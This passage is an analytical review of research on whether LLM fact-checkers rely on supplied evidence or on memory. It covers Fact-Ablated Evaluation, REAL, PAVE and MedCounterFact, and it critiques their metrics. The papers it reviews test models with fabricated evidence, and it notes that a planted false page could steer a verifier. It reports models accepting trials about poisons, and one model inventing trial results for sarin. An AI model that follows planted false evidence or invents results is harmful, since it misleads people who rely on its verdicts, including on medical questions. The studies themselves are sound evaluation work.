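The scores are easier to read as shares of all claims. Llama 3.1 8B labels 83.08% of FEVER claims correctly and has an Immediate Sensitivity of 43.79%, so about 47% of claims still get the original correct label after the first deletion (83.08 × (1 − 0.4379)). The table gives the same calculation for every model and dataset, with each cell showing the percentage of claims that have the original correct label before any deletion, after the first and after the fourth. SciFact pairs scientific claims with research paper abstracts, Climate-FEVER pairs climate claims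 with Wikipedia sentences, and Check-COVID pairs COVID-19 claims with scientific and medical sources.

| Model | FEVER | SciFact | Climate-FEVER | Check-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 → 47 → 27 | 83 → 43 → 6 | 69 → 44 → 19 | 83 → 46 → 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 87 → 39 → 19 | 83 → 31 → 1 | 65 → 16 → 2 | 89 → 30 → 2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 83 → 27 → 4 | 76 → 20 → <1 | 52 → 10 → 0 | 84 → 26 → <1 |
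| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81 → 20 → 1 | 77 → 18 → 2 | 49 → 13 → 2 | 80 → 23 → 3 |

After the first deletion of evidence, Llama kept between 52% and 63% of its correct verdicts, depending on the dataset. The other three models lost more than half of theirs on every dataset, and Gemini lost at least 70%. Deng and colleagues conclude that current models rely more on parametric knowledge than on the evidence, but even if every surviving verdict came from parametric knowledge, this would be true only of Llama. All four models are small or fairly old, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current ones.

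When models changed their verdict, they almost always changed it to NOT ENOUGH INFO. Switches between SUPPORTS and REFUTES were rare, at most 2.98% for any model and dataset, so random answer changes do not explain the falling shares.

Ideal Offset is the least reliable of the three scores because it leaves out the starting accuracy. A verifier that answered NOT ENOUGH INFO to everything would score 100%. On Climate-FEVER, Gemini has a better Ideal Offset than GPT-4o mini (94.12% against 92.80%), but it started with 49% of claims right and GPT-4o mini with 65%. Relative to those starting points, Gemini kept an average of 12.1% of its accuracy over the four rounds and GPT-4o mini kept 11.0%. Lower is better here, so the published ranking reverses.

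### Training on each claim with and without its evidence

Deng and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B to withhold its verdict when the evidence is missing. Their method, REAL (Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning), uses each FEVER training claim twice. With the full text *S*, the target output is the correct verdict *l*\* and the list of evidence sentences *E*\*. With those sentences deleted, the target is NOT ENOUGH INFO (NEI) and an empty list. The loss for a claim *c* is

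*L* = −log *P*(*l*\*, *E*\* | *c*, *S*) − log *P*(NEI, ∅ | *c*, *S* \ *E*\*)

A model that ignores the deletion gives the same probabilities for both texts. Its probabilities for the correct verdict and citations and for the empty NOT ENOUGH INFO answer therefore sum to at most 1, so this loss is at least 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39. A model that responds to the deletion can give the right target a probability of 0.9 in each case, for a loss of 0.21.

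The method needs a complete list of evidence. FEVER's annotators marked enough sentences to justify a verdict, but not necessarily every sentence that could justify it. If an unmarked sentence still supports the claim, the second half of the loss trains the model to give a wrong answer. Deng and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5 32B independently pick out the evidence, and added the sentences that a majority chose to the list. They call this step evidence enhancement.

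The table compares four ways of training the same Llama model on FEVER. Each cell gives the model's accuracy in percent with the full text, then the percentage of claims that still get the original correct label after the first deletion.

| Training | FEVER | SciFact | Climate-FEVER | Check-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 96.18 → 86 | 90.04 → 81 | 84.45 → 81 | 87.91 → 80 |
| Enhanced evidence, no deletions | 96.06 → 86 | 91.07 → 78 | 84.79 → 78 | 91.08 → 79 |
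| Deletions, original evidence | 94.28 → 1 | 87.97 → 6 | 77.40 → 5 | 83.45 → 5 |
| REAL (both) | 95.66 → 1 | 89.39 → 7 | 74.86 → 3 | 88.90 → 7 |

On FEVER, an accuracy test would not distinguish ordinary fine-tuning from REAL, because their scores differ by only half a percentage point. Their Immediate Sensitivity, however, is 10.75% for ordinary fine-tuning and 99.06% for REAL.

The low sensitivity after ordinary fine-tuning is weak evidence that the model relies on memory. Deng and colleagues excluded NOT ENOUGH INFO claims, so this model trained only on SUPPORTS and REFUTES examples and may have learned never to use the third label. A fairer comparison would include FEVER's own NOT ENOUGH INFO claims in the fine-tuning data.

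REAL's score on FEVER is unsurprising, since the test closely resembles the training. The results on the other three datasets are more informative because the model had no training on them, yet it still dropped more than 92% of its correct verdicts after the first deletion. REAL had a similar effect on Qwen2.5 7B, raising its Immediate Sensitivity from 59.95% to 99.04% on FEVER and from 53.13% to 90.14% on Check-COVID. These results do not show whether the trained models would follow evidence that is present but false.

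### Whether grounding costs accuracy

According to Deng and colleagues, REAL improves evidence dependence without sacrificing fact-checking performance. The performance claim holds against the untrained Llama model, which REAL beats on all four datasets. It does not hold against ordinary fine-tuning on Climate-FEVER, where REAL's accuracy was 74.86%, compared with 84.45% for fine-tuning. On the other datasets, the two methods differed by at most 1 point, with REAL slightly ahead on Check-COVID.

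That comparison mixes two changes, because REAL adds both the deletions and the enhanced evidence. Comparing rows that use the same evidence isolates the effect of the deletions. Adding them lowered accuracy in all eight such comparisons, by 0.4 to 9.9 points, though the smallest differences could be chance because each model was trained only once.

Part of the loss may come from how the test is scored. The data contains no NOT ENOUGH INFO claims, so every refusal to give a verdict on the full text counts as an error, even when the evidence is thin. Climate-FEVER supplies isolated sentences from several sources instead of a coherent document, so a cautious verifier may refuse more often there. The ordinary model's 84% is also less impressive than it looks, because the model still got 81% of the claims right after the sentences it cited were removed.

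Strict accuracy partly accounts for this by requiring both the correct verdict and at least one correct evidence sentence. On Climate-FEVER, REAL reaches 68.69% strict accuracy, compared with 61.85% for ordinary fine-tuning. But the gain comes from the enhanced evidence. The model trained on enhanced evidence without deletions reached about 75%, so the deletions also lowered strict accuracy by about 6 points.

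Accuracy counts all errors equally, but their practical effect depends on which kind REAL makes. A fact-checker can pass a claim wrongly marked NOT ENOUGH INFO to a person, whereas a confident wrong verdict may go unnoticed.

### Did the verifier cite the right sentences?

A verdict can survive the deletion because the verifier cited the wrong sentence and the real evidence is still there. The gap between ordinary and strict accuracy limits how many of these cases can be the simplest kind, where the verdict is correct but the verifier cited none of the annotated evidence. On FEVER, this gap is 83.08 − 76.27 ≈ 7 percentage points for Llama, so such cases can account for at most 7 of the 47 points that survived the first deletion. The limit is 5 of 39 points for GPT-4o mini and 2 of 20 for Gemini.

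Incomplete citation could matter more. Llama cited 69% of the annotated evidence sentences in FEVER, so about 31% remained after the first deletion, and one remaining sentence may be enough to settle a claim. But incomplete citation does not explain why the models differ, because Gemini left slightly more of the evidence in place (about 33%) and kept far fewer of its verdicts.

A citation can also be correct without having influenced the verdict. Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Role of Evidence in Data-Driven Fact-Checking*, point out that a model can name the evidence it used without this establishing that the evidence drove its prediction. They instead estimated how much each piece of evidence contributed using LIME and SHAP, two standard methods that remove many different combinations of pieces and record how the verifier's output changes. The part of the output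 that the pieces do not explain goes into a remainder, which reflects the claim, the verifier's default answers and anything else that stays constant.

In this analysis, the evidence contributed substantially to the verdicts of Llama 3.1 70B, and more than it did to those of two smaller models fine-tuned for fact-checking. On AVeriTeC, both smaller models' verdicts depended mostly on factors other than the evidence. Bussotti and colleagues treat the Llama result as qualitative only, because the cost of running the model limited them to 100 combinations per claim instead of 500. They also found that the 8B version of Llama was much worse than the 70B version at labelling both claims and evidence, by more than 20 points in some tests. Llama's poor results in Fact-Ablated Evaluation may therefore be partly due to model size.

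The later rounds of Fact-Ablated Evaluation help correct for wrong citations, since each round removes more text. Between the first and fourth deletions on FEVER, the share of surviving verdicts fell from 47% to 27% for Llama and from 20% to 1% for Gemini. Deleting more sentences should not have changed a verdict that rested on memory alone. Nearly all the Gemini verdicts that survived the first deletion must therefore have depended on the remaining text, either because it contained real evidence or because the model was more likely to answer when it had related text to cite.

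Llama's 27% is harder to interpret because if a verifier cites nothing, or cites a sentence number that does not exist, there is nothing to delete. The next round then presents the same text, and the verifier will probably give the same answer until the test ends. Deng and colleagues observed both kinds of faulty citation, so a verdict that appears stable over several rounds may be the same answer to unchanged text.

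### When enough evidence remains

A verdict that stays the same after evidence is removed may also be correct, if the remaining text still justifies it. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that redundant or unannotated evidence makes it hard to tell whether a model used the evidence or recalled the answer. People would have to read the remaining text to find out how often it still justifies the verdict.

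Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) tested this on an earlier generation of verifiers in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on FEVER, VitaminC and HoVer, the last of which has claims that require evidence from several Wikipedia pages. They then took claims that all three models had judged correctly and removed either a whole sentence from the evidence or an optional part of one, such as a date, an adjective or a subordinate clause. Three annotators judged whether the remaining evidence was still sufficient, without using their own knowledge, and their agreement was high (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect). The resulting test set is called SufficientFacts.

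The table shows how the annotators judged the 1,000 cases, 200 per row, in which all three models still treated the evidence as sufficient.

| What was removed | Evidence now insufficient | Removed fact repeated elsewhere | Removed part irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence, FEVER | 119 | 20 | 61 |
| Sentence, HoVer | 156 | 12 | 32 |
| Part of a sentence, FEVER | 51 | 3 | 146 |
| Part of a sentence, HoVer | 55 | 6 | 139 |
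| Part of a sentence, VitaminC | 49 | 5 | 146 |
| Total | 430 | 46 | 524 |

The models were wrong in 430 cases and right in 570. The closest match to Fact-Ablated Evaluation is the 200 cases in which the researchers removed whole sentences from FEVER evidence. Even in these, the models were right to keep their verdict in 81 cases.

That 40% can't simply be subtracted from the later results. Fact-Ablated Evaluation deletes sentences that the verifier has cited, which are less likely to be irrelevant. It also leaves the rest of the document in place, so a deleted fact is more likely to be repeated elsewhere than in the test by Atanasova and colleagues, which started from the annotated evidence alone. Human labels for a sample of claims after each round would show how many of the surviving verdicts were errors.

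The models' mistakes also depended on what was missing. They noticed a missing date in 63% of the cases where it mattered, but a missing adverbial modifier in only 21%. For example, one claim is that Richard Rutowski "heavily revised" a screenplay. Without the word "heavily", the evidence shows that he revised it but not how much. A test that deletes whole sentences would not detect this weakness.

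Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the 430 errors came from patterns in the claims or from world knowledge, but one of their own checks counts against this for two of the datasets. Given claims without evidence, the models trained on FEVER and VitaminC returned a verdict in fewer than 4% of cases, compared with up to 36% on HoVer (for BERT). The FEVER and VitaminC models often did return a verdict when only part of the evidence was missing, so something in the remaining text, such as words it shared with the claim, must have prompted the verdict.

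"Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence" trained models on shortened evidence. To create examples for one model, it removed parts of the evidence and kept the cases that the other two models judged insufficient. It also took a sentence from the same document that shared many words with the claim. The label stayed the same when this sentence was added to the full evidence, and the sentence alone was treated as insufficient. Training on these examples raised BERT's macro-F1 on the HoVer part of SufficientFacts from 58.15 to 74.98.

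Unlike REAL, this training also improved scores on the ordinary test sets, by 0.3 to 2.6 points across all three models and all three datasets. The difference may be due to the choice of test claims. A model that has learned to recognise insufficient evidence can gain points on the FEVER and VitaminC tests because they include NOT ENOUGH INFO claims, but it could only lose points on the tests used for REAL.

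### How much comes from memory

Language models can produce many of the surviving verdicts from memory. Llama-3-8B, as reported earlier, got 75.3% of FEVER verdicts right from the claim alone, well above the 47% that survived the first deletion. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) asked Llama 3.1 to check claims without evidence, and it answered "Not Enough Evidence" for nearly half of them and reached a verdict on the rest. But a model that can answer from memory when asked to may not do so when told to use only the evidence.

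Deng and colleagues looked for signs of parametric knowledge by comparing the model's neuron activations under two prompts. One prompt supplied evidence and told the model to rely on it strictly, and the other supplied only the claim and told the model to use general knowledge. For each prompt, they ranked the neurons by how strongly they activated and kept the top ones that together made up 90% of the total activation. The two sets overlapped by 73.3%. Deng and colleagues interpret the neurons found only with the second prompt as a sign of parametric knowledge that may compete with the evidence.

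The comparison does not establish that, because the two prompts also differ in their instructions and length, and either difference could activate different neurons. It also does not show that those neurons affect the verdict after a deletion. Switching them off and repeating the deletions would test directly whether they do.

Their other internal measurement follows the model through the rounds. They recorded the final layer's hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model produces its next word, just before the model began its answer. Let *h*<sub>0</sub> be this state with the full evidence, *h*<sub>*r*</sub> the state after *r* deletions, and *h*<sub>*K*</sub> the state with the general-knowledge prompt. The alignment is

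cos(*h*<sub>*r*</sub> − *h*<sub>0</sub>, *h*<sub>*K*</sub> − *h*<sub>0</sub>)

The alignment is 1 if the deletions move the state straight towards the general-knowledge state and 0 if they move it at a right angle to that direction. On FEVER, SciFact and Check-COVID, the alignment rose steadily for the untrained Llama model and stayed flatter for the REAL-trained one. On Climate-FEVER, the two models' confidence intervals overlapped.

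Only the rise in alignment is informative, because both differences start from *h*<sub>0</sub> and so tend to point the same way. Three unrelated states with the same spread would have an alignment of about 0.5. On SciFact, the alignment rose from 0.427 to 0.456, a change in angle from about 65 to 63 degrees. This rise may have a simpler cause, since the general-knowledge prompt contains no document and every deletion makes the evidence prompt more like it. Deleting the same number of irrelevant sentences would show how much of the drift comes from the shorter text alone.

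A more direct test is to give the verifier evidence unrelated to the claim. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) does this for 300 claims, replacing their evidence with items written for other claims. A model with 9 billion parameters still gave a verdict on 43 claims, and one with 27 billion parameters did so on 21. The smaller model was correct on 27 (9% of all claims) and the larger on 17 (6%). Memory probably contributed to these correct verdicts, but the smaller model answered "refuted" in 32 of its 43 verdicts, so a default answer could explain some of them.

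These shares are far below Llama's 47%, but they come from different models and claims. They fit the pattern in the older classifiers, which seldom gave a verdict without evidence but often gave one when the evidence was incomplete. Some first-round verdicts therefore probably survived because the text still justified them, and others because text on the right topic prompted the model to answer from memory or guess. The published scores do not show how many verdicts fall into each group.

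### Memorised test items

A model may remember the test itself. FEVER's claims and labels have been public since 2018, so a model could have seen a claim with its verdict during training. Xu and Yan (2025), in *TripleFact*, measured how much this kind of contamination can raise scores in fake news detection. They fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on data that included test material, and varied the kind of material and its share of the training data.

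In one test, the model judged 157 claims from current posts on X, with ten web pages for each claim. Its score rose from 0.62 to 0.85 when its training data consisted entirely of labelled test items. On 200 real and invented news stories without supporting pages, the score rose from 0.40 to 0.52. The paper's headline claim that contamination inflates performance by "up to 23%" matches the first gain, which is 23 percentage points, or a relative increase of 37%.

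The score on current claims is the share of correct answers multiplied by the share of answers that cite at least three sources, so a score of 0.85 requires at least 85% of answers to be correct. The untrained model got 66.4% of the claims right, so better citation alone could not have produced the gain. Memorised labels therefore raised accuracy by at least about 19 points, even with web pages in the prompt.

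The labels made most of the difference. Training on the same items without labels raised the score on current claims by only 6 points, and training on related web content lowered it. The 23 points came from deliberate and extreme contamination, with three passes over data consisting only of labelled test items. They show how large the effect can be, but not how much existing models' FEVER scores are inflated.

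Xu and Yan also tested a way to detect such memorisation. They replaced the names in claims with invented ones and added a short description of each, so that "Pfizer" became "VaxGen", a pharmaceutical company. GPT-4o mini was 3 points more accurate on the renamed claims than on the originals before contamination, but 18 points less accurate after full contamination with labelled items. GPT-4o mini also made the replacements, and only 85% of them were usable without correction, so the renaming needs checking.

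The same replacement would strengthen Fact-Ablated Evaluation. If the names change in both the claim and the document, a model can no longer recall the fact or the test item. If it still reached the same verdict after all the relevant sentences were deleted, it would have to be relying on the claim's wording, the remaining text or a guess. Comparing these results with those for the original claims would estimate how much memory contributes.

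## Evidence rewritten to be false: PAVE and MedCounterFact

Rewriting a sentence of the evidence to be false tests whether a verifier follows the evidence or its parametric knowledge when the two conflict, while removing the sentence tests whether the verifier needed it. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) calls this kind of disagreement a context-memory conflict. It differs from a contradiction between two passages, as in VitaminC-Mixed, and from a contradiction within a model's memory, which appears when the model gives different answers to the same question phrased differently.

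Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) introduced PAVE (Prior-Aware Verifier Evaluation), a test of this conflict, in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*. PAVE first records a model's prior verdict, which is the verdict it gives without evidence. This distinguishes a model misled by false evidence from one that was already wrong.

### The verdict before the evidence

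Sun and colleagues asked each model for a verdict on each claim ten times, without evidence and with some randomness in the output. A model counts as confident about a claim if all its verdicts agree, and as uncertain otherwise. Each verdict is also right or wrong, which gives four possible states.

Agreement between runs was a poor sign of knowledge. GPT-4o mini gave confident verdicts on 96% of the claims, but only 65% of those verdicts were right. Ten runs may also be too few. For Llama 3 8B, the share of uncertain claims levelled off only after about 20 runs, so the test probably classed some uncertain claims as confident.

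The claims come from the fact-checking websites PolitiFact and Snopes and from QuanTemp, which also supplied NumPert's claims. GPT-4o produced two kinds of false evidence for them. For the first kind, it listed the names, dates and places relevant to the verdict and replaced each with another of the same type. In one example, it changed the location of American strikes on Houthi targets from Yemen to Oman and the date from March 2025 to March 2026.

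The second kind reverses the meaning of the evidence. GPT-4o received the claim and its correct label, and had to write realistic but fabricated evidence for the opposite verdict. This evidence is a new text rather than a small edit, so its length, style and level of detail can change along with the facts.

Swapping names in the evidence may not make it contradict the claim. A report about Oman in 2026 does not settle a claim about Yemen in 2025, and a verifier that keeps its verdict may do so only because the evidence is about something else. This could explain why every model except Llama 3 8B kept fewer of its correct verdicts when the meaning was reversed than when names were swapped. Sun and colleagues conclude instead that conflicts of meaning are harder to resist.

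Three annotators checked 100 of the rewrites and judged that 88% gave the intended misleading signal (90% of those with swapped names and 86% of those with reversed meaning). About one rewrite in eight may therefore not mislead, and a model that keeps the right verdict on one of these has not shown that it can resist false evidence.

The audit did not cover the accurate evidence, which also has problems. One false claim is that Mitt Romney's health care law was bankrupting Massachusetts. The accurate evidence, as printed, only describes the signing of the law and its influence on federal legislation. The fabricated evidence mentions rising premiums and limited access to care. Neither text shows whether the state was going bankrupt, but the models could answer only "support" or "refute".

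### Correction, persistence and Margin

PAVE has two main scores. The correction rate (CR) is the share of wrong prior verdicts that become right when the model receives accurate evidence. The persistence rate (PR) is the share of right prior verdicts that stay right when it receives false evidence. A third score combines them:

Margin = CR − (1 − PR) = CR + PR − 1

The term 1 − PR is the rate at which false evidence misleads the model, so a positive Margin means accurate evidence corrects the model more often than false evidence misleads it. The Margin would be 0 both for a model that ignored all evidence (CR 0, PR 1) and for one that followed all evidence (CR 1, PR 0).

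The published Margins are sums of two such scores, one for confident verdicts and one for uncertain ones. For DeepSeek-v3, the calculation is

(0.7170 + 0.4075 − 1) + (0.4405 + 0.6699 − 1) = 0.1245 + 0.1104 ≈ 0.235

The sum can range from −2 to 2 instead of −1 to 1. It also gives both states equal weight, although only 7% of DeepSeek-v3's prior verdicts were uncertain. The last column of the table below shows the result of applying the formula once to all of a model's verdicts, using the totals reported by Sun and colleagues.

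| Model | Right without evidence | Persistence rate, all verdicts | Correction rate, all verdicts | Published Margin | Margin, all verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 64% | 70% | 43% | +0.235 | +0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 55% | 52% | +0.085 | +0.07 |
| Phi-4 | 42% | 49% | 53% | −0.004 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3 32B | 88% | 51% | 32% | −0.115 | −0.17 |
| Mistral 7B | 15% | 62% | 27% | −0.190 | −0.11 |
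| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 40% | 27% | −0.521 | −0.33 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61% | 31% | 34% | −0.661 | −0.36 |

DeepSeek-v3 ranks first and Llama 3 8B ranks last under both calculations. But Phi-4's Margin becomes positive, Qwen3 and Mistral swap ranks, and GPT-4o mini scores almost the same as Llama.

Sun and colleagues use Qwen3 to argue that high accuracy without evidence does not make a verifier reliable. Qwen3 gave the right verdict from memory on 87.72% of claims, but it was right both from memory and after reading false evidence on only 44.70%. For DeepSeek-v3, the figures were 64.17% and 45.06%. The results show that Qwen3 lost its whole lead. Sun and colleagues call this a reversal of the ranking, but the two models ended up only 0.36 points apart, and Qwen3's persistence rate for confident verdicts had a standard deviation of 23 points.

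Mistral's 15% accuracy is hard to believe, because guessing between two labels would get about half of the claims right. Reversing all of Mistral's verdicts would get 85%. An error in reading or scoring its answers seems more likely than the model being wrong that often, so its other scores are doubtful too.

Each model corrected fewer than half of its confident errors when given accurate evidence. One possible reason is weak evidence, as in the Romney example. Another is the prompt's instruction to use the supplied information "and your internal knowledge", since a model that kept a confident wrong verdict was partly following it.

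When a model's verdict varies between runs, the rates also include changes due to chance. Suppose a model gives the right verdict in six of ten runs without evidence. Even if adding evidence had no effect, a new run would "correct" each of the four wrong verdicts with a probability of 60%. Repeating the question without evidence and comparing the rates would show how much of the correction is due to the evidence.

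The scores also depend heavily on the dataset. Sun and colleagues repeated the test with two models on 3,000 health claims that had more than two possible labels. Phi-4's Margin on these claims was −0.001. Llama 3 8B's was −0.007, compared with −0.661 on the main dataset, so the main results do not establish that Llama is generally more easily misled than corrected.

### Recent events and larger models

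PAVE also includes 3,995 claims about events in 2024 and 2025, taken from Wikipedia's current events page. Sun and colleagues kept only claims that concerned events after the models' training data ended and that a model got wrong without evidence. They then supplied accurate evidence.

Llama 3 8B corrected 97% of its verdicts and Qwen3 corrected 89%. The other models corrected fewer: DeepSeek-v3 57%, GPT-4o mini 56%, Mistral 36%, Gemini 26% and Phi-4 25%. Five of the seven models corrected more errors here than on the older claims, while Gemini and Phi-4 corrected far fewer. Sun and colleagues suggest that models generally accept new information more readily than they give up a wrong answer.

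However, all the recent claims are true, so a model that answered "support" whenever it received any text would correct every error. Llama's 97% may therefore partly reflect a tendency to answer "support", and Gemini's low score may reflect strictness about evidence. For example, one claim is that Chelsea beat Paris Saint-Germain 3–0 in the 2025 Club World Cup final, but the evidence, as printed, names only the finalists and the stadium, not the winner. A test with false claims about recent events would show whether a model learns from new evidence or just agrees with the claim.

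Some of the published odds exaggerate the difference between old and new claims. Sun and colleagues convert each correction rate (CR) into odds, CR/(1 − CR). For older claims where GPT-4o mini was uncertain and wrong, they print odds of 0.345, but the correction rate of 57.59% gives 0.5759/0.4241 ≈ 1.36. The rate is probably correct, because it also agrees with the reported fall in the number of errors. For recent events they print odds of 9.23, but the rate of 68.25% gives 2.15. The paper's contrast of 9.23 with 0.35 therefore shrinks to 2.15 against 1.36. Llama's printed odds for recent events are too low, at 38.37 where the rate gives about 86, so the contrast for Llama remains large.

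Sun and colleagues tested Llama 3 models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The Margin rose with size and reached 0.50 for the largest model. The smallest models kept many correct verdicts when given false evidence, but they also kept many wrong ones when given accurate evidence, which suggests that they were not using the evidence.

*MillStone* (2025) reports the opposite result for ConflictBank, a 2024 dataset of claims and evidence, where larger models were more susceptible to conflicting evidence than smaller ones from the same family. Both findings can be true if larger models respond more to evidence of every kind, since PAVE's Margin rises when a model accepts corrections. But in PAVE the 70-billion-parameter model also resisted false evidence better than the 8-billion one, so greater responsiveness does not fully explain the results.

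### Choosing between memory and evidence by stability

Sun and colleagues also propose a way to decide, claim by claim, whether to trust the evidence. They ask the model for a verdict *K* times with the evidence and *K* times without it, and record the probability *p* that it gives to "True" each time. For each set of answers they calculate

JSD = *H*(*p̄*) − (1/*K*) Σ *H*(*p*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Here *p̄* is the average probability, and *H*(*p*) = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*) is the binary entropy, which is 0 for a certain answer and 1 for an even chance. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures disagreement between runs. If one run gives 0.9 and another 0.1, then *p̄* = 0.5 and JSD = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. If both runs give 0.5, the JSD is 0, so a model that is equally unsure every time counts as perfectly stable.

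The method subtracts the JSD with evidence from the JSD without it. If the result is at or below a threshold between −0.08 and −0.06, it returns the verdict from memory. Otherwise, it returns the verdict from the evidence. The method therefore uses the evidence unless it makes the answers clearly less stable. For a claim about arrests in high schools, the JSD was 0.001 without evidence and 0.224 with misleading evidence, so the method returned the verdict from memory.

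With *K* = 5, the method had the highest overall accuracy on four of six models and the second highest on the other two, compared with up to eight alternatives. Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies with correct and incorrect evidence. On GPT-4o mini, the method scored 61.26%, and a simpler alternative scored 61.12%. The simpler alternative asks the model whether the evidence is correct and uses the evidence only if the answer is yes.

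Neither result is impressive on a task with two labels, and the comparison omits the simplest alternative, ignoring the evidence. A model that answers from memory gives the same verdict whatever the evidence, so its overall accuracy equals its accuracy without evidence. For Qwen3, accuracy without evidence was 87.72% in the main PAVE results, compared with 62.97% for the stability method. Answering from memory also beat the stability method by about 2 points for GPT-4o mini and Gemini. The two experiments used different amounts of randomness and may have used different claims, but the 25-point gap for Qwen3 still needs an explanation.

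Stability is at best an indirect sign of truth. With GPT-4o mini, answers based on evidence were more stable when they were right than when they were wrong, but answers from memory were about equally stable whether right or wrong. A well-written fabrication would pass the stability test if it led the model to the same wrong verdict every time.

### Poison as medicine: MedCounterFact

While PAVE's false evidence is meant to look plausible, *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on medical evidence that any reader should doubt. It started with 203 questions that had clear answers in Cochrane reviews, which are expert summaries of clinical research. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another, and comes with reports of randomised trials, about two on average. The models could also answer "Uncertain",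 which plays a role similar to NOT ENOUGH INFO.

GPT-5 mini then replaced the name of the treatment throughout the question and the trial reports and left everything else unchanged. There were four kinds of replacement:

- invented words, such as "blirbex"
- real treatments for other conditions
- everyday objects, such as a bowling ball or a SIM card
- toxic or illegal substances, such as mustard gas or heroin, with "(toxic dose)" added where only an overdose is life-threatening

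The resulting dataset, MedCounterFact, has 809 items. Mo and colleagues tested nine models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, two sizes of Llama 3.1, Llama 4 Maverick, two versions of OLMo 3 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, and HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model related to Qwen2.5.

Without the trial reports, the models answered "Uncertain" more often about the replacements than about the original treatments. With the reports, their answers were nearly the same for both. When the evidence concerned toxic substances, up to 80% of outputs gave no sign that anything was wrong. Mo and colleagues found no refusals in 1,600 sampled outputs.

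Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the outputs for awareness and agreed with human annotators on 90% of a sample of 70. Its errors mostly understated the models' awareness, since about one in seven of its "no awareness" labels was wrong. The true maximum may therefore be somewhat below 80%.

Telling the models to question the evidence, and to prefer "Uncertain" if it seemed implausible, had little effect. Even with this prompt, replacing the treatment raised the share of "Uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points for every model. Telling the models to answer as an experienced clinician did not help, and neither model size nor training to reason made a consistent difference.

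Two models had further help. In one set-up, Gemini first inspected the text and flagged implausible or dangerous parts. In the other, the model first answered from memory and then received that answer alongside the trials. With either kind of help, the models mentioned problems more often and answered "Uncertain" slightly more often, but they still tended to accept the evidence.

Models can reach the same answer in several ways, as their written reasoning shows. HuatuoGPT concluded without comment that a "hammer" relieved children's ear pain better than a placebo. Qwen2.5 reached the same conclusion but wrote "hammer (ibuprofen)", apparently having worked out which drug the trial had tested. Its answer is right about the real trial, and it is sensible to read "hammer" as an error in the text.

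Mo and colleagues also examined how Qwen2.5 internally represents the word "toaster". They trained a simple classifier to distinguish household objects from treatments and applied it to the model's representation at each mention of the word. After about six mentions in the altered trials, the classifier labeled "toaster" a treatment. The same number of mentions scattered through unrelated trial sentences did not produce this shift, so medical vocabulary alone is not the cause. The result covers only one word in one model.

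The meaning of an unchanged answer depends on the replacement term and the original answer. If the replacement is an invented word, following the trials is right, because a real new drug would look just as unfamiliar. If it is a toxic substance, an unchanged answer does not always recommend the poison, because the original answer is "No Difference" in 46% of the source questions. However, that answer may still imply that a poison is no more harmful than a placebo.

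Models could also give bad answers without being shown false evidence. When GPT-5 mini was asked, without being given any trials, whether the nerve agent sarin improved patients' health more than support for managing their own illness, it invented results for both groups and answered that there was no difference.

### What a verdict should mean

PAVE counts it as a failure when false evidence changes a correct verdict. In VitaminC, by contrast, the verdict is supposed to follow the evidence, and Fact-Ablated Evaluation treats reliance on parametric knowledge as the failure. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) also requires models to follow the evidence, even when it is false. Its test changes values in real tables and asks questions about them. One altered table lists Mont Blanc at 4,500 metres and Monte Rosa at 4,634, although Mont Blanc is actually higher.

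Suppose the claim is that Mont Blanc is higher than Monte Rosa. The two tests would score the same responses in opposite ways.

| Response | Altered-table test | PAVE |
|---|---|---|
| REFUTES, as the table implies | Success ("source-faithful") | Failure (misled) |
| SUPPORTS, as is true in reality | Failure ("prior-override") | Success (persistent) |
| The table conflicts with what is known | Probably "wrong-other" | Not available |

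The disagreement is about whether the verdict should be based on this evidence, which makes REFUTES correct, or on whether the claim is true, which makes SUPPORTS correct.

The evidence reading ties a verdict to a text, so a reader can check it. If the system cites a table, the reader can open it and find and correct any error, but nobody can inspect the source of a fact the model retained from training. The instructions in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* accordingly forbid the model to infer truth from "model memory". *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* prefers "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because many systems never assess the evidence itself, and warns that stronger statements about the world would be dangerous.

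The truth of some claims also depends on context. *AmbiFC* gives the example "the legal drinking age is 18", which evidence about the United Kingdom supports and evidence about the United States refutes. In other tasks, the supplied text defines the right answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) studies language models that grade answers against a reference. A model fails at this task if it relies on its own beliefs instead of the reference.

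The main objection is that people consult a fact-checker to find out whether a claim is true, and most will read SUPPORTS as "true" whatever the documentation says. If the system accepts any text, anyone who can plant a false page in its search results can get a favourable verdict. The survey's argument also supports only modest labels, and the fact that many systems do not assess their evidence does not justify leaving it unassessed.

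Datasets made from real fact-checks also have this problem. *AVeriTeC* (2023) told annotators to label each claim using only the information on the fact-checking site and to assume that everything reported there was accurate. That assumption is reasonable when professional fact-checkers have already assessed the sources, but not when a verifier reads pages straight from a search engine.

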